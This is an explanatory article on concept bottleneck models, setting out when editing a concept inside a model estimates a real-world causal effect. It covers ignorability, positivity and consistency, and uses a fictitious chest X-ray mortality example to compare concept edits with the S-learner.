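# Concept interventions and causal effects: when editing a concept estimates a do-intervention, and the bias it shares with the S-learner

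## Concept edits and the three effects they could measure

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two stages. It first uses the input to predict a set of concepts, which are named attributes that people understand, such as "bone spur" for a knee X-ray. It then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. A user can therefore replace a concept's predicted value by hand and see what outcome the model would have predicted instead.

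Researchers who build these models call overwriting a concept's value an intervention. In the study of cause and effect, the word already meant doing something to the world, such as giving a drug or raising a tax. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose a doctor switches off the concept "fluid around the lung" in a model and the predicted risk of death falls by eight percentage points. Draining the fluid may change the patient's risk by about that much or by a very different amount, and the model's prediction alone does not settle which. *Concept edit* is a clearer name for overwriting a value inside a model, and *do-intervention* is the standard name for setting a variable in the world.

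### The edit, step by step

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and gave it its current form. Their model chains two functions. The first, g, predicts concepts ĉ = g(x) from an input x. The second, f, is the outcome predictor, which predicts the outcome ŷ = f(ĉ) from those concepts. The whole model is f(g(x)), so x can influence ŷ only through ĉ. They tested it on grading knee arthritis and identifying birds. The arthritis task had 36,369 data points, ten concepts that radiologists had scored (such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space) and a severity grade from 0 to 3 as the outcome. The bird task had 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts and 200 species as outcomes.

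A concept edit on such a model goes as follows:

1. Run g on the input to get the predicted concepts.
2. Pick one concept and overwrite its predicted value with another.
3. Leave all the other predicted concepts as they were.
4. Run f on the altered list and compare the new prediction with the old one.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same procedure in notation, replacing ĉ with an edited list c′ and recomputing the prediction from c′. The procedure has hardly changed since, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes a user who overwrites predicted concepts with their true values. After an edit, some newer models, reviewed in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), also update the remaining concepts, which the plain edit leaves unchanged.

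The value to write in at step 2 depends on what f takes as input. In some of the bird models, f took logits instead of zeros and ones. Logits are unbounded scores that a logistic function converts into probabilities. Koh and colleagues therefore set a concept's logit to the 5th percentile of its training values to mean "absent" and to the 95th to mean "present". They called this choice ad hoc. It matters when interpreting the size of the change, because a user who picked the 1st and 99th percentiles would generally get a bigger change from the same model and the same bird.

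If the outcome predictor bypasses the bottleneck by also receiving the raw input, an edit changes only one of the two routes by which the concept can influence the prediction. Koh and colleagues point out that one can then no longer intervene cleanly on a single concept. Laguna and colleagues extended editing to ordinary networks with no bottleneck. They train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's internal activations. They then search for activations close to the original ones from which the probe predicts the desired concepts, and run the rest of the network on those. This edit is looser, since the search may change activations that carry information about other concepts too.

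Most published experiments use edits to correct mistakes. The user replaces a wrong concept value with the true one, which should improve the prediction. On the knee task, correcting two concepts cut the root mean squared error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. Laguna and colleagues measure this improvement with a score they call intervenability, which is the expected prediction loss before the edit minus the expected loss after it. Editing a concept that is only correlated with the outcome can score as well as editing one that causes it, because the goal is to predict better for a patient whose condition doesn't change.

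In the other use, the user asks a what-if question by entering a value that is not true of the case. Koh and colleagues give the example of a patient for whom the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not predicted a narrow joint space. An edit used this way starts to sound like a causal claim, so it matters what the claim is about.

### A chest X-ray, a drain and a hidden cause

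Laguna and colleagues motivate their work with a doctor who annotates the findings in a chest X-ray, and they test it on two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, that each come with 14 yes-or-no attributes from radiologists' reports. Imagine a concept bottleneck model for films of that sort whose outcome is death within 30 days. (The model, the patient and all the figures are fictitious, and the figures make for easy arithmetic rather than good medicine.) Two of its concepts are pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, which the pressure of the fluid can bring about. With every other concept at a fixed value, the outcome predictor is

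f(C, A) = 0.05 + 0.08·C + 0.03·A

where C is 1 if there is an effusion and 0 if not, and A is 1 or 0 in the same way for atelectasis. A patient arrives with both, and the predicted risk of death is 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.16.

Pleural effusion is a good example because doctors can intervene on it directly, by draining the fluid through a needle or tube in the chest. Many concepts in this literature have no corresponding real intervention. For example, it is hard to say what it would mean to change the shape of a bird's beak without changing the rest of the bird.

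To work out what draining would do, one needs a description of how the patient's body works, as opposed to how the model computes. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a list of equations with one for each variable, where each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. For the example:

- U is 1 if the patient has advanced cancer. Nobody recorded this.
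- C, the effusion, depends on U and on chance. Of the patients with an effusion 35% have the cancer, and of those without one 5%.
- A, the atelectasis, depends on C and on chance.
- X, the film, depends on C, on A and on whatever else shows up in an X-ray, such as the patient's build or a tube in the chest.
- Y is 1 if the patient dies within 30 days, which happens with probability 0.04 + 0.02·C + 0.03·A + 0.20·U.

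A do-intervention, written do(C = c), replaces the equation for C with C = c and leaves the other equations unchanged. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain this as setting a variable's value while breaking its dependence on its causal parents, to simulate an action rather than a change in what somebody observes. Draining the fluid is do(C = 0). Afterwards C is 0 whether or not the patient has cancer, and the patient is as likely to have cancer as before.

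Observing C = 0 selects a different group of patients, those in whom a radiologist finds no effusion, and only 5% of them have the cancer. Their death rate isn't the rate that the effusion patients would have after draining. The cancer accounts for the difference. It is an unobserved confounder, a common cause of the concept and the outcome that no record mentions.

The outcome predictor is correct as a predictor. Averaging the equation for Y over the cancer rates gives 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.05 for patients with neither condition, and 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.13 for those with an effusion only. These are the values of f, so a model trained on unlimited data from this hospital would converge to f.

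Statisticians often express do-interventions through potential outcomes. Y(1) is what happens to the patient within 30 days if the effusion stays, and Y(0) is what happens if the doctor drains it. Only one of these outcomes occurs for each patient, so nobody can compute an individual's difference from data alone. Averages are easier to estimate. The average of Y(c) over a group of patients is E[Y | do(C = c)], where E stands for the expected value. This need not equal E[Y | C = c], the average outcome among patients who happen to have that value. Ignorability is the condition that lets us replace one with the other within groups of patients who share the same recorded covariates.

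### Within the model

The within-model effect is the change in the prediction when somebody overwrites a concept value inside the model. Writing r̂ for the predicted values of all the other concepts, it is

f(1, r̂) − f(0, r̂)

For the patient with the effusion and the collapsed lung, this is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. We can compute it without a second X-ray or a needle procedure.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) formalize this quantity in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. They treat the network itself as a structural causal model in which the input determines some internal features, those features determine the concept representations, and those representations determine the output, with no arrow that bypasses the concepts. To define the effect of one concept, they replace its representation with a different one, keep the other representations fixed,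 and subtract the original output from the new output.

Seen this way, a concept edit is a do-intervention on a step of a computation rather than on a patient. It also can't be confounded, because once the concept representations are fixed, the output depends only on them and possibly on random noise in the last stage of the network, which Rountree and colleagues assume is independent of everything upstream. Ignorability therefore holds by construction. They caution that the effects are the model's own, and "not a claim about inputs or observations to output effects".

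So an edit measures the within-model effect without any assumption about medicine. But few people want to know this effect for its own sake. A developer usually wants to know how the model behaves on real films, and a doctor wants to know what happens to patients.

### From the world to the prediction

The concept-to-prediction effect is the developer's quantity: how much the prediction changes when the concept changes in the world and the model receives the new input that results. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it for classifiers of any kind, with or without a bottleneck. If h(X) is the output of the whole model for the image X (for a concept bottleneck model, h(X) = f(g(X))), the causal concept effect is

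CaCE = E[h(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[h(X) | do(C = 0)]

The causal chain runs from the concepts to the image, and from the image to the classifier's output. The first link is the process that produced the image, which nobody can fully specify for a street scene or a human chest. The second is the classifier, which we can inspect and run. When Goyal and colleagues controlled how the images were produced, they computed the effect exactly. Otherwise, they approximated it with a generative model that produces pairs of images differing in one concept.

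One of their controlled experiments shows how this effect can differ from correlation. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. When they recoloured a bar and changed nothing else, the prediction stayed the same, so the CaCE of colour was zero. Yet colour received the maximum score of 1.0 from TCAV, a popular method that tests a network's sensitivity to a concept along a direction in its activations.

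The same bars show that CaCE is a property of the model under test. If the two orientations are equally common, a bottleneck model for this dataset with colour as its only concept can do no better than give a green bar a 90% chance of being vertical and a red bar a 10% chance. Recolouring a bar would then shift the model's prediction by 0.8, even though the bar's orientation would stay the same.

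Measuring the concept-to-prediction effect for the patient requires a second film after the fluid is drained. Suppose the lung, no longer compressed, has re-expanded. If g gets both concepts right, the new prediction is f(0, 0) = 0.05, and the effect is 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11. This is larger than the within-model effect of 0.08 because the edit left the atelectasis concept at 1.

Strictly, Goyal and colleagues' definition would not give 0.11. They assume that one can change a single concept without changing the others, and note that this can fail, for example when concepts are mutually exclusive. Under that assumption, the second image is a retouched film, with the fluid painted out and the lung still collapsed, and the prediction is f(0, 1) = 0.08. If g detects every concept without error, the effect measured on the retouched film equals the within-model effect.

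Real concept predictors make errors, and then even this agreement fails. Suppose the second film shows the drainage tube still in place, and that tubes mostly appeared next to fluid in the training films. Then g may still predict an effusion. If it does, the new prediction is f(1, 0) = 0.13, since the lung has re-expanded, and the concept-to-prediction effect shrinks to 0.03. The within-model effect is still 0.08, because an edit bypasses g.

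### From the world to the outcome

The doctor's quantity is the concept-to-outcome effect, the change in the real outcome when the concept changes in the world:

E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Neither f nor g appears in it. It would have the same value if nobody had ever trained a model.

For patients like this one, the risk without draining is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.16, as the model predicts. Draining removes the 0.02 due to the fluid and the 0.03 due to the collapsed lung, but it doesn't affect the cancer, which 35% of them still have. The risk after draining is 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.11, so the concept-to-outcome effect is 0.05. The within-model effect of 0.08 overstates it by more than half.

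The second film gives a worse estimate. The model predicts a risk of 0.05 from it, but the true risk of a drained patient is 0.11, even though g made no error and f was exactly right about the patients in its training data. Most of the training patients with clear films had never had this patient's illness.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, present both the concept-to-prediction and concept-to-outcome effects for text. They started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite each one as the diner would have written it had one aspect of the meal been different (food, service, ambiance or noise), for a total of 15,089 texts. Other people then rated the texts from one to five stars. In their toy example, a review praising the lobster and the decor but complaining of a rude waiter gets four stars, and the version in which the lobster is terrible gets two.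 They call the difference between the two human ratings, minus two stars, the individual treatment effect. The difference between a sentiment classifier's outputs on the same two texts is the individual causal concept effect, a single-case version of the CaCE. If the classifier's output did not depend on food, this effect would be zero, while the effect on readers' ratings would still be minus two stars.

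### What the builders of these models claim

Koh and colleagues wrote that their interventions work on the model's own estimate of a concept, "not on that concept in reality", and that they were not asking whether changing the true concept would change the true label. They also considered it an advantage that the concepts need not cause the outcome. Suppose, as in their example, that swelling is closely correlated with arthritis grade but does not cause arthritis, so inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not make it arthritic. A bottleneck model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling value can still improve accuracy. The within-model effect of swelling might then be large while its concept-to-outcome effect is zero.

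They added that their notion of causality was similar to that of Goyal and colleagues, and both do concern the model's prediction rather than the true outcome. But Goyal and colleagues change the concept in the image and let the whole network process the result, while a concept edit starts halfway through the network. The two effects can differ considerably, as in the drainage tube example (0.03 and 0.08).

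The framework of Bjøru and colleagues helps distinguish the three effects by separating three components. A causal model M describes how the concepts influence one another in the world, as effusion influences atelectasis. A mapping α turns the concepts, together with unknown factors such as the background of the picture, into the input x. The model h turns x into a prediction. A change in the world affects the prediction through M, α and h in turn, and Bjøru and colleagues set out to explain this relationship. A concept edit takes place entirely inside h. The concept-to-outcome effect depends only on M, provided M includes the outcome.

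They also separate the prediction ŷ from the true attribute y. The input always causes the prediction, which is a function of it, but it rarely causes the true attribute. More often the attribute is one of the causes of the input, or the two have common causes. For example, the grey levels on an X-ray film don't cause a patient's death, except through what doctors decide after reading it, so retouching the film would not prevent the death.

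Bjøru and colleagues tested this kind of edit on celebrity photographs. Among people without grey hair whom a classifier had labelled young, generating a version of the photograph with grey hair changed the label to old with probability 0.318. They caution that the comparatively poor quality of their generated images of grey hair may have contributed to this result, so the exact figure is uncertain. Whatever the right figure is, giving a person grey hair has no effect on their age.

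In some well-known test cases, the input does cause the outcome. The outcome in the restaurant data is a rating that people gave after reading the text. Similarly, radiologists assign knee grades by looking at the X-ray and, according to Koh and colleagues, use the same concepts as the model. On a task like that, editing the joint-space concept to remove narrowing comes close to testing how the grading rules work, and a well-trained outcome predictor has a fair chance of predicting the resulting grade correctly. Success on the knee task is little evidence that the same approach would work for death within 30 days, because that outcome isn't assigned by reading the X-ray.

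The three effects can agree. If cancer is equally common among patients with and without effusions, the fluid does not affect the lung, and g makes no errors, the coefficient of C in the outcome predictor drops from 0.08 to 0.02, and the within-model, concept-to-prediction and concept-to-outcome effects all equal 0.02. These conditions are assumptions about the world or the model, and the edit would look the same without them. Which of the three effects does a concept edit give, and under what assumptions?

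## The conditions under which a concept edit equals a do-intervention

A concept edit always gives the within-model effect. When a short list of conditions holds, it also gives the concept's effect on the outcome among cases that share the same values of the other concepts. Ignorability is the most demanding of these conditions. This second result follows from treating the concept as the treatment and applying the standard argument for identifying a treatment effect, which means expressing the effect in quantities that can be computed from observed data.

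### From the intervention to the prediction

Write C for the concept that the user edits, R for the list of all the other concepts, and r for the values on that list. Suppose for now that the concept predictor g makes no errors, so C and R have their true values. The claim to prove is

E[Y | do(C = c), R = r] = E[Y | C = c, R = r]

On the left is the average outcome if somebody set the concept to c in every case with R = r. On the right is the average outcome among the cases with R = r that had the value c anyway. Four steps lead from the left-hand side to the model's prediction:

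1. E[Y | do(C = c), R = r] = E[Y(c) | R = r]. This is the definition of the potential outcome, as long as setting C does not alter R.
2. E[Y(c) | R = r] = E[Y(c) | C = c, R = r], by ignorability. Among cases with the same other concepts, those that have the value c do not differ in their potential outcomes from the rest. This step also requires positivity, because the right-hand side is an average over cases with C = c and R = r, and there must be some.
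3. E[Y(c) | C = c, R = r] = E[Y | C = c, R = r], by consistency. For a case that already has the value c, the outcome that occurred is Y(c).
4. E[Y | C = c, R = r] = f(c, r), if the outcome predictor has learned the conditional mean, which is the average outcome at each combination of concept values.

Step 1 needs its proviso because E[Y | do(C = c), R = r] conditions on the value R has after the intervention. If setting C changed R, the cases with R = r after the intervention would not be the same as those with R = r before it.

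*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) relies on the same three assumptions (consistency, ignorability and positivity) to estimate how taking advanced mathematics affects students' college enrolment. For a concept, applying the four steps at c = 1 and at c = 0 and subtracting gives

f(1, r) − f(0, r) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = r]

The left-hand side is what the user sees after an edit. The right-hand side is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the average effect among cases with the same values of the covariates, which here are the other concepts.

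To get the effect for the whole population, average over R:

E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σ_r E[Y | C = c, R = r] · P(R = r)

This is the adjustment formula. It weights each r by its share of the whole population, rather than its share among the cases with C = c, because setting C does not change R. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring feature importance, uses the same premise at the same point in its proof, namely that no causal path leads from the treated variables to the covariates.

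The fictitious hospital can serve as a check if its records also include advanced cancer as a concept K and no patient has a collapsed lung. The probability of death is then 0.04 + 0.02·C + 0.20·K. Of 10,000 patients, 2,000 have an effusion. As before, 35% of the patients with an effusion have the cancer, compared with 5% of the other 8,000.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
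| Effusion and cancer | 700 | 182 | 0.26 |
| Effusion only | 1,300 | 78 | 0.06 |
| Cancer only | 400 | 96 | 0.24 |
| Neither | 7,600 | 304 | 0.04 |

Editing the effusion concept changes the prediction by 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.02 for a patient with cancer and by 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 for one without, which is the true effect in both groups. Overall 11% of the patients have cancer, so the adjustment formula gives

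E[Y | do(C = 1)] = 0.26 × 0.11 + 0.06 × 0.89 = 0.082

E[Y | do(C = 0)] = 0.24 × 0.11 + 0.04 × 0.89 = 0.062

and the difference is 0.02 again. Comparing the raw death rates (260 of 2,000 against 400 of 8,000) gives 0.08, the same figure as an edit gave when the model had no cancer concept.

Partial dependence plots, a common tool for inspecting predictive models, also show the average prediction after making the same edit to every case in a dataset. *Prediction of Workplace Injuries* (2019) credits Zhao and Hastie with noticing that this average matches the adjustment formula. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) adds their condition that the plot shows a causal effect only if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion.

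### Ignorability in potential outcomes and in graphs

In the language of potential outcomes, ignorability is

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ C | R

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". At the hospital, take all the patients with the same value of K. If nobody in that group had fluid around the lung, the patients who in fact have an effusion would die at the same rate as those who don't. The two rates would also match if everybody had fluid.

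The back-door criterion puts the condition in terms of a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the textbook form that *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) quotes from Judea Pearl and co-authors, R satisfies the criterion for C and Y if

- no variable in R is a descendant of C, meaning a direct or indirect effect of it, and
- R blocks every path between C and Y that contains an arrow into C.

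R blocks a path if R contains the middle variable of a chain (A → B → D) or a common cause (A ← B → D) on that path. A collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into (A → B ← D), also blocks the path unless R contains the collider or one of its descendants.

Ignorability and the back-door criterion agree in the hospital example. Its equations are C = k(K, V) and Y = h(C, K, W), where V is everything else that affects whether a patient has an effusion, W is everything else that affects death, and V and W are independent. Setting C = c gives Y(c) = h(c, K, W). Among patients with the same K, C varies only with V and Y(c) varies only with W, so C and Y(c) are independent and ignorability holds. In the graph, the only back-door path is C ← K → Y, and K blocks it. If K is removed from the concepts, ignorability fails because C and Y(c) both vary with K, and nothing blocks the back-door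 path.

More generally, an open back-door path is a source of variation that C and Y(c) share, which ignorability rules out. The back-door criterion always implies ignorability. Ignorability implies the back-door criterion if R contains no effects of C and no two open paths cancel exactly. Causal researchers usually assume that such cancellations don't occur.

Adding concepts can destroy ignorability as well as secure it. Suppose chest surgery causes effusions and affects survival only through them, while unrecorded frailty raises the risk of death. Both surgery and frailty lead staff to take the film at the bedside. The path effusion ← surgery → bedside film ← frailty → death is closed because two arrows meet at bedside film. A developer who adds "bedside film" to the concepts, perhaps because it predicts death well, opens the path. Among patients filmed at the bedside, those who had no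 surgery are more likely to be frail. Patients without an effusion are less likely to have had surgery, so they die more often than they would if they were no frailer than patients with one. An edit therefore understates the harm of the effusion.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, proved a closely related result for the features of any predictive model. The change in the model's output equals a causal effect if the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome Y and nothing that Y affects. These conditions satisfy the path-blocking half of the back-door criterion. Any back-door path that ends with an arrow into Y must pass through one of Y's direct causes, all of which are inputs, and holding that cause fixed blocks the path. A back-door path that reaches Y from one of Y's effects must contain a collider, and this collider blocks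 the path because no input is an effect of Y.

This condition allows hidden variables if they affect the outcome only through recorded ones. For example, the hospital would not need to record smoking if it affected death only through cancer and effusions. *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) also allows any variable to go unrecorded if it does not appear in the formula for the effect.

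A complete list of direct causes is a demanding requirement, but it covers edits of every concept on the list, while ignorability concerns one concept at a time. At the hospital with K on record, editing the effusion concept gives the effect of the fluid. Editing K holds the effusion fixed even though cancer causes effusions, so it gives only the effect that cancer has apart from the fluid. Li and colleagues call this a controlled direct effect. They show that, under their condition, the same difference in predictions estimates either this effect or the CATE, depending on the direction of the arrows between the features. A user who doesn't know the direction can therefore have a correct estimate without knowing which effect it measures.

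Data cannot confirm ignorability, which *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) lists among the provably untestable conditions. If the hospital deletes its cancer column, its records show a death rate of 0.13 with an effusion and 0.05 without. Now consider a second hospital that has no cancer patients, where effusions are as common and the fluid itself raises the risk of death from 0.05 to 0.13. The two hospitals' records look the same and lead to the same f, so an edit gives 0.08 at both, which is correct only at the second.

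Assigning the concept at random would ensure ignorability. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, note that randomised trials secure identification this way, while studies of existing records have to assume it. Researchers can't randomise most concepts in an image dataset, so they usually have to justify ignorability from knowledge of how the outcome came about.

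Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, used about 20,000 felony arrests in a large US county to study whether prosecutors' charging decisions depended on race. Ignorability is unusually plausible in this setting. The treatment was race as the prosecutor perceives it when reading the arresting officer's report. If prosecutors see only that report and the researchers have all of it, no cause of the decision is hidden from the researchers. Ignorability fails if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researchers lack and those statements are more common in cases from one racial group. Similarly, a concept model of knee grades leaves no cause of the grade hidden if its concepts cover everything the graders looked at.

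### When the outcome causes the concept

For a concept edit to equal a do-intervention, the concept has to come before the outcome in the causal order, even though the adjustment formula looks the same whichever way the arrow between C and Y runs. The bird task doesn't meet this condition, because a bird's species causes its plumage. Painting a white bar on a bird's wing leaves its species unchanged, so Y(0) = Y(1) = Y and the concept-to-outcome effect is zero.

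The model's answer still changes. Suppose two species are equally common, and 90% of species A birds have a wing bar, compared with 30% of species B birds. Among birds with a bar, the share of species A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Among birds without one, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. A perfectly trained outcome predictor therefore raises the probability of species A by 0.625 when a user adds the bar. More training data would not change this, and no hidden confounder causes it.

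Both forms of ignorability rule this case out. Y(c) is the same as Y here, so if C and Y(c) were independent given R, the wing bar would carry no information about the species once the other concepts were known. Any concept that adds information about the species violates this condition. In the graph, the arrow from Y to C is a path with an arrow into C, and it has no intermediate variable that R could contain, so adding more attributes can't block it.

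Many diagnostic tasks also involve predicting a cause from its effect. For example, pneumonia causes a shadow on a chest film, and a model diagnoses the pneumonia from the shadow.

### Combinations of concepts that never occurred

If no case in the data has C = c and R = r, the average in step 2 does not exist, but f still returns a number. Suppose the hospital also records mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lung, as a concept M, and every mesothelioma patient in the training data had an effusion. The product (1 − C)·M is then zero for every training patient, so adding 0.10·(1 − C)·M to the outcome predictor changes none of its predictions on the training data. But an edit that removes the effusion from a mesothelioma patient lowers the predicted risk by 0.02 with the original predictor and raises it by 0.08 with the altered one. Both predictors fit the training data equally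 well, so the result of the edit depends on how the model happens to extrapolate.

The bird data are an extreme case. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept values, so the 112 attributes occur in at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible combinations. Editing a single attribute leads to another combination in the data only if some other species differs only in that attribute. Rountree and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their own network on the same birds. In their other experiments, they compared inputs in which one concept is replaced by a mutually exclusive one while every other label stays the same. They could not find enough test images for such comparisons in the bird data, so they switched each concept to "absent" instead.

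A developer can check positivity, unlike ignorability, by counting the training cases that have the edited combination of concepts. The count will often be zero, because even fourteen yes-or-no findings allow 16,384 combinations.

### More than one way to remove an effusion

Consistency requires that "setting C to 0" describe one action, or several that lead to the same outcome. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* rules out different versions of a treatment level. In an example from *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, an Advanced Placement course and an International Baccalaureate course in mathematics have to count as the same intervention. One student's enrolment also must not depend on how many classmates took the course.

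A doctor can remove an effusion by drawing off the fluid through a needle, by operating, or by treating a failing heart with drugs so that the body absorbs the fluid. Suppose the needle adds 0.005 to the risk of death and an operation adds 0.03. If the fluid accounts for 0.02 of a patient's risk, the needle lowers the total risk by 0.015 and the operation raises it by 0.01. "The risk if C were 0" could mean the risk after either procedure. The model's f(0, r) probably matches neither, because most training patients without an effusion never had one and so never went through any procedure to remove it.

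Redefining the treatment can help when the intervention is unclear. Nobody can say what altering a person's race would involve, so Gaebler and colleagues defined the intervention as altering the mention of race in a report before a prosecutor reads it, which a researcher can do. This narrows the question to how prosecutors respond to what they read. Treatments involving concepts such as beak shape may need to be redefined in the same way.

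### Other concepts that respond to the edit

The derivation fails at step 1 if the edited concept causes any of the other concepts. Feuerriegel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking. If a model predicts diabetes from smoking and body mass index, switching its smoking input from yes to no leaves out the change in body mass index that stopping would cause. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves the corresponding result for partial dependence plots, which show a feature's direct effect but not its effects through other features.

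*Prediction of Workplace Injuries* seems wrong to present a worker's tenure as blocking the one back-door path from age to injury. A back-door path needs an arrow into age, and tenure does not affect age. The arrow more plausibly runs from age to tenure, in which case adjusting for tenure removes part of the effect of age instead of bias.

Whether a variable comes before or after the treatment depends on which treatment is being studied. In the study by Gaebler and colleagues, the arrest happens after the police officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. The researchers can therefore hold the facts of the arrest fixed when estimating the effect of the prosecutor's perception, but not when estimating the effect of the officer's.

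The same condition matters for the concept-to-prediction effect. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) considered a model that rates the attractiveness of a face from features that include smiling and high cheekbones, where smiling affects the cheekbones. They showed that two concept-based models can match on the data but differ in what they would have predicted had the person smiled. Their test for whether a model's features permit a definite answer involves only the descendants of the edited feature. It does not involve unobserved confounders, although these matter greatly for the real outcome.

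### An outcome predictor that has not learned the average

Step 4 can fail even if everything about the world is favourable. In the hospital that records cancer, the fluid might add 0.02 to the risk of patients without cancer and 0.10 to the risk of those with it. If the outcome predictor can only add up a fixed contribution from each concept, least squares with unlimited data gives the fluid a contribution of about 0.035 for everybody. That is too high for patients without cancer and much too low for those with it. It also differs from the average effect, which is 0.02 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.029.

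A flexible model avoids this error but usually needs regularisation, a penalty on complexity during training. *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2022) warns that regularisation may bias the treatment's effect towards zero.

### Why the within-model effect needs none of this

The within-model effect does not involve Y, so the conditions on patients and birds do not apply to it. Consistency holds because the outcome predictor gives the same output for the same concept values, whether g supplied them or a user typed them in. The direction is right because the computation runs from concepts to prediction. f need not have learned the conditional mean, since f itself is the object of study. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes replacing a predicted concept with its true value as a special case of a do-intervention, which is correct as a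 statement about the model's own equations.

Rountree and colleagues proved ignorability for their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), which adds a concept layer and a new output stage to a frozen pretrained network. Ignorability here means Ŷ(m) ⊥ M | X, where X is the input, M is the concept representations the network produces, and Ŷ(m) is the output with those representations fixed at m. It holds because, given X, only noise in the output stage can vary Ŷ(m), and that noise is independent of M.

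The argument requires the bottleneck because, if the pretrained network's internal features also fed the output stage directly, noise in those features would affect both the concepts and the output, just as the hidden cancer affects both effusions and deaths. Rountree and colleagues leave the study of effects in the data-generating process to future work.

They assume positivity, even though a model without noise returns a definite answer for any combination of concepts. During training they replace concept representations with draws from a learned distribution, and those draws should resemble representations the network produces. In two of their three test domains, when they mix representations from different inputs, they also build only combinations of labels that occur in the data.

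One of these domains is a flight simulator in which a chase aircraft holds its position behind a leader. The four concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, and two are active at any time. In CCW-Net, the active concepts accounted for 94.5% of the effect on the output. In an earlier design, the Concept Wrapper Network, they accounted for 50.0%, about what an even spread over all four concepts would give, although it recognised the concepts almost as accurately. On the bird data, the figures were 91.3% for CCW-Net and 41.6% for a concept bottleneck model.

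Rountree and colleagues regard a low share as a defect because they want an explanation to name the concepts that drive the output. But a low share need not mean that the prediction is flawed. The absence of a wing bar is evidence about a bird's species, and a model that responds to it may be using that evidence correctly.

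## The outcome predictor as an S-learner

Changing one input of a predictive model and subtracting the two predictions is also a standard way to estimate treatment effects. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, named it the S-learner because it uses a single model. It is a meta-learner, a method that turns almost any prediction model, from a linear regression to a neural network, into an estimator of treatment effects.

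Write w for the treatment (1 or 0) and x for the covariates, which here are recorded facts about a case rather than an image. The S-learner has three steps:

1. Fit one model, m(x, w), that predicts the outcome from the covariates and the treatment together, using all the data.
2. For a case with covariates x, compute m(x, 1) and m(x, 0).
3. Subtract. The estimated CATE is m(x, 1) − m(x, 0).

The model in step 1 handles the treatment just as it handles age or blood pressure.

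The S-learner was in use before it had that name. *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (Caron, Baio and Manolopoulou, 2021) traces it to two papers from 2011, and *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (Okasa, 2022) finds early versions in marketing research from 2002. Epidemiologists have an older name, g-computation, for fitting such a model and averaging the predicted difference over everyone in the data. G-computation is the adjustment formula with a fitted model in place of the true averages.

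A concept edit matches the S-learner item by item:

| S-learner | Concept edit | Hospital that records cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment w | The edited concept C | Effusion |
| Covariates x | The other concepts R | Cancer |
| Model m(x, w) | Outcome predictor f(c, r) | Predicted risk of death |
| m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) | f(1, r) − f(0, r) | 0.26 − 0.24 = 0.02 for a patient with cancer |

A developer who trains an outcome predictor performs step 1, and a user who edits a concept performs steps 2 and 3, even if neither is thinking about treatment effects. The assumptions also match. Künzel and colleagues require that there be no hidden confounders, which is ignorability. They also require that the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates, be bounded away from 0 and 1, which is a slightly stricter form of positivity.

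### S-learners that explain classifiers

Abraham and colleagues have already adapted the S-learner to concepts, though with a different outcome, the output of a sentiment classifier. It is one of the explanation methods they compared on restaurant reviews. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from a review's labels for the four aspects of the meal, each positive, negative or unknown. To estimate the effect of worse food, they change the food label, keep the other three, and subtract the regression's original output from the new one. Because a new review may have no labels, they predict them from its text. They say only the S-learner and one other method in their comparison control for confounding concepts.

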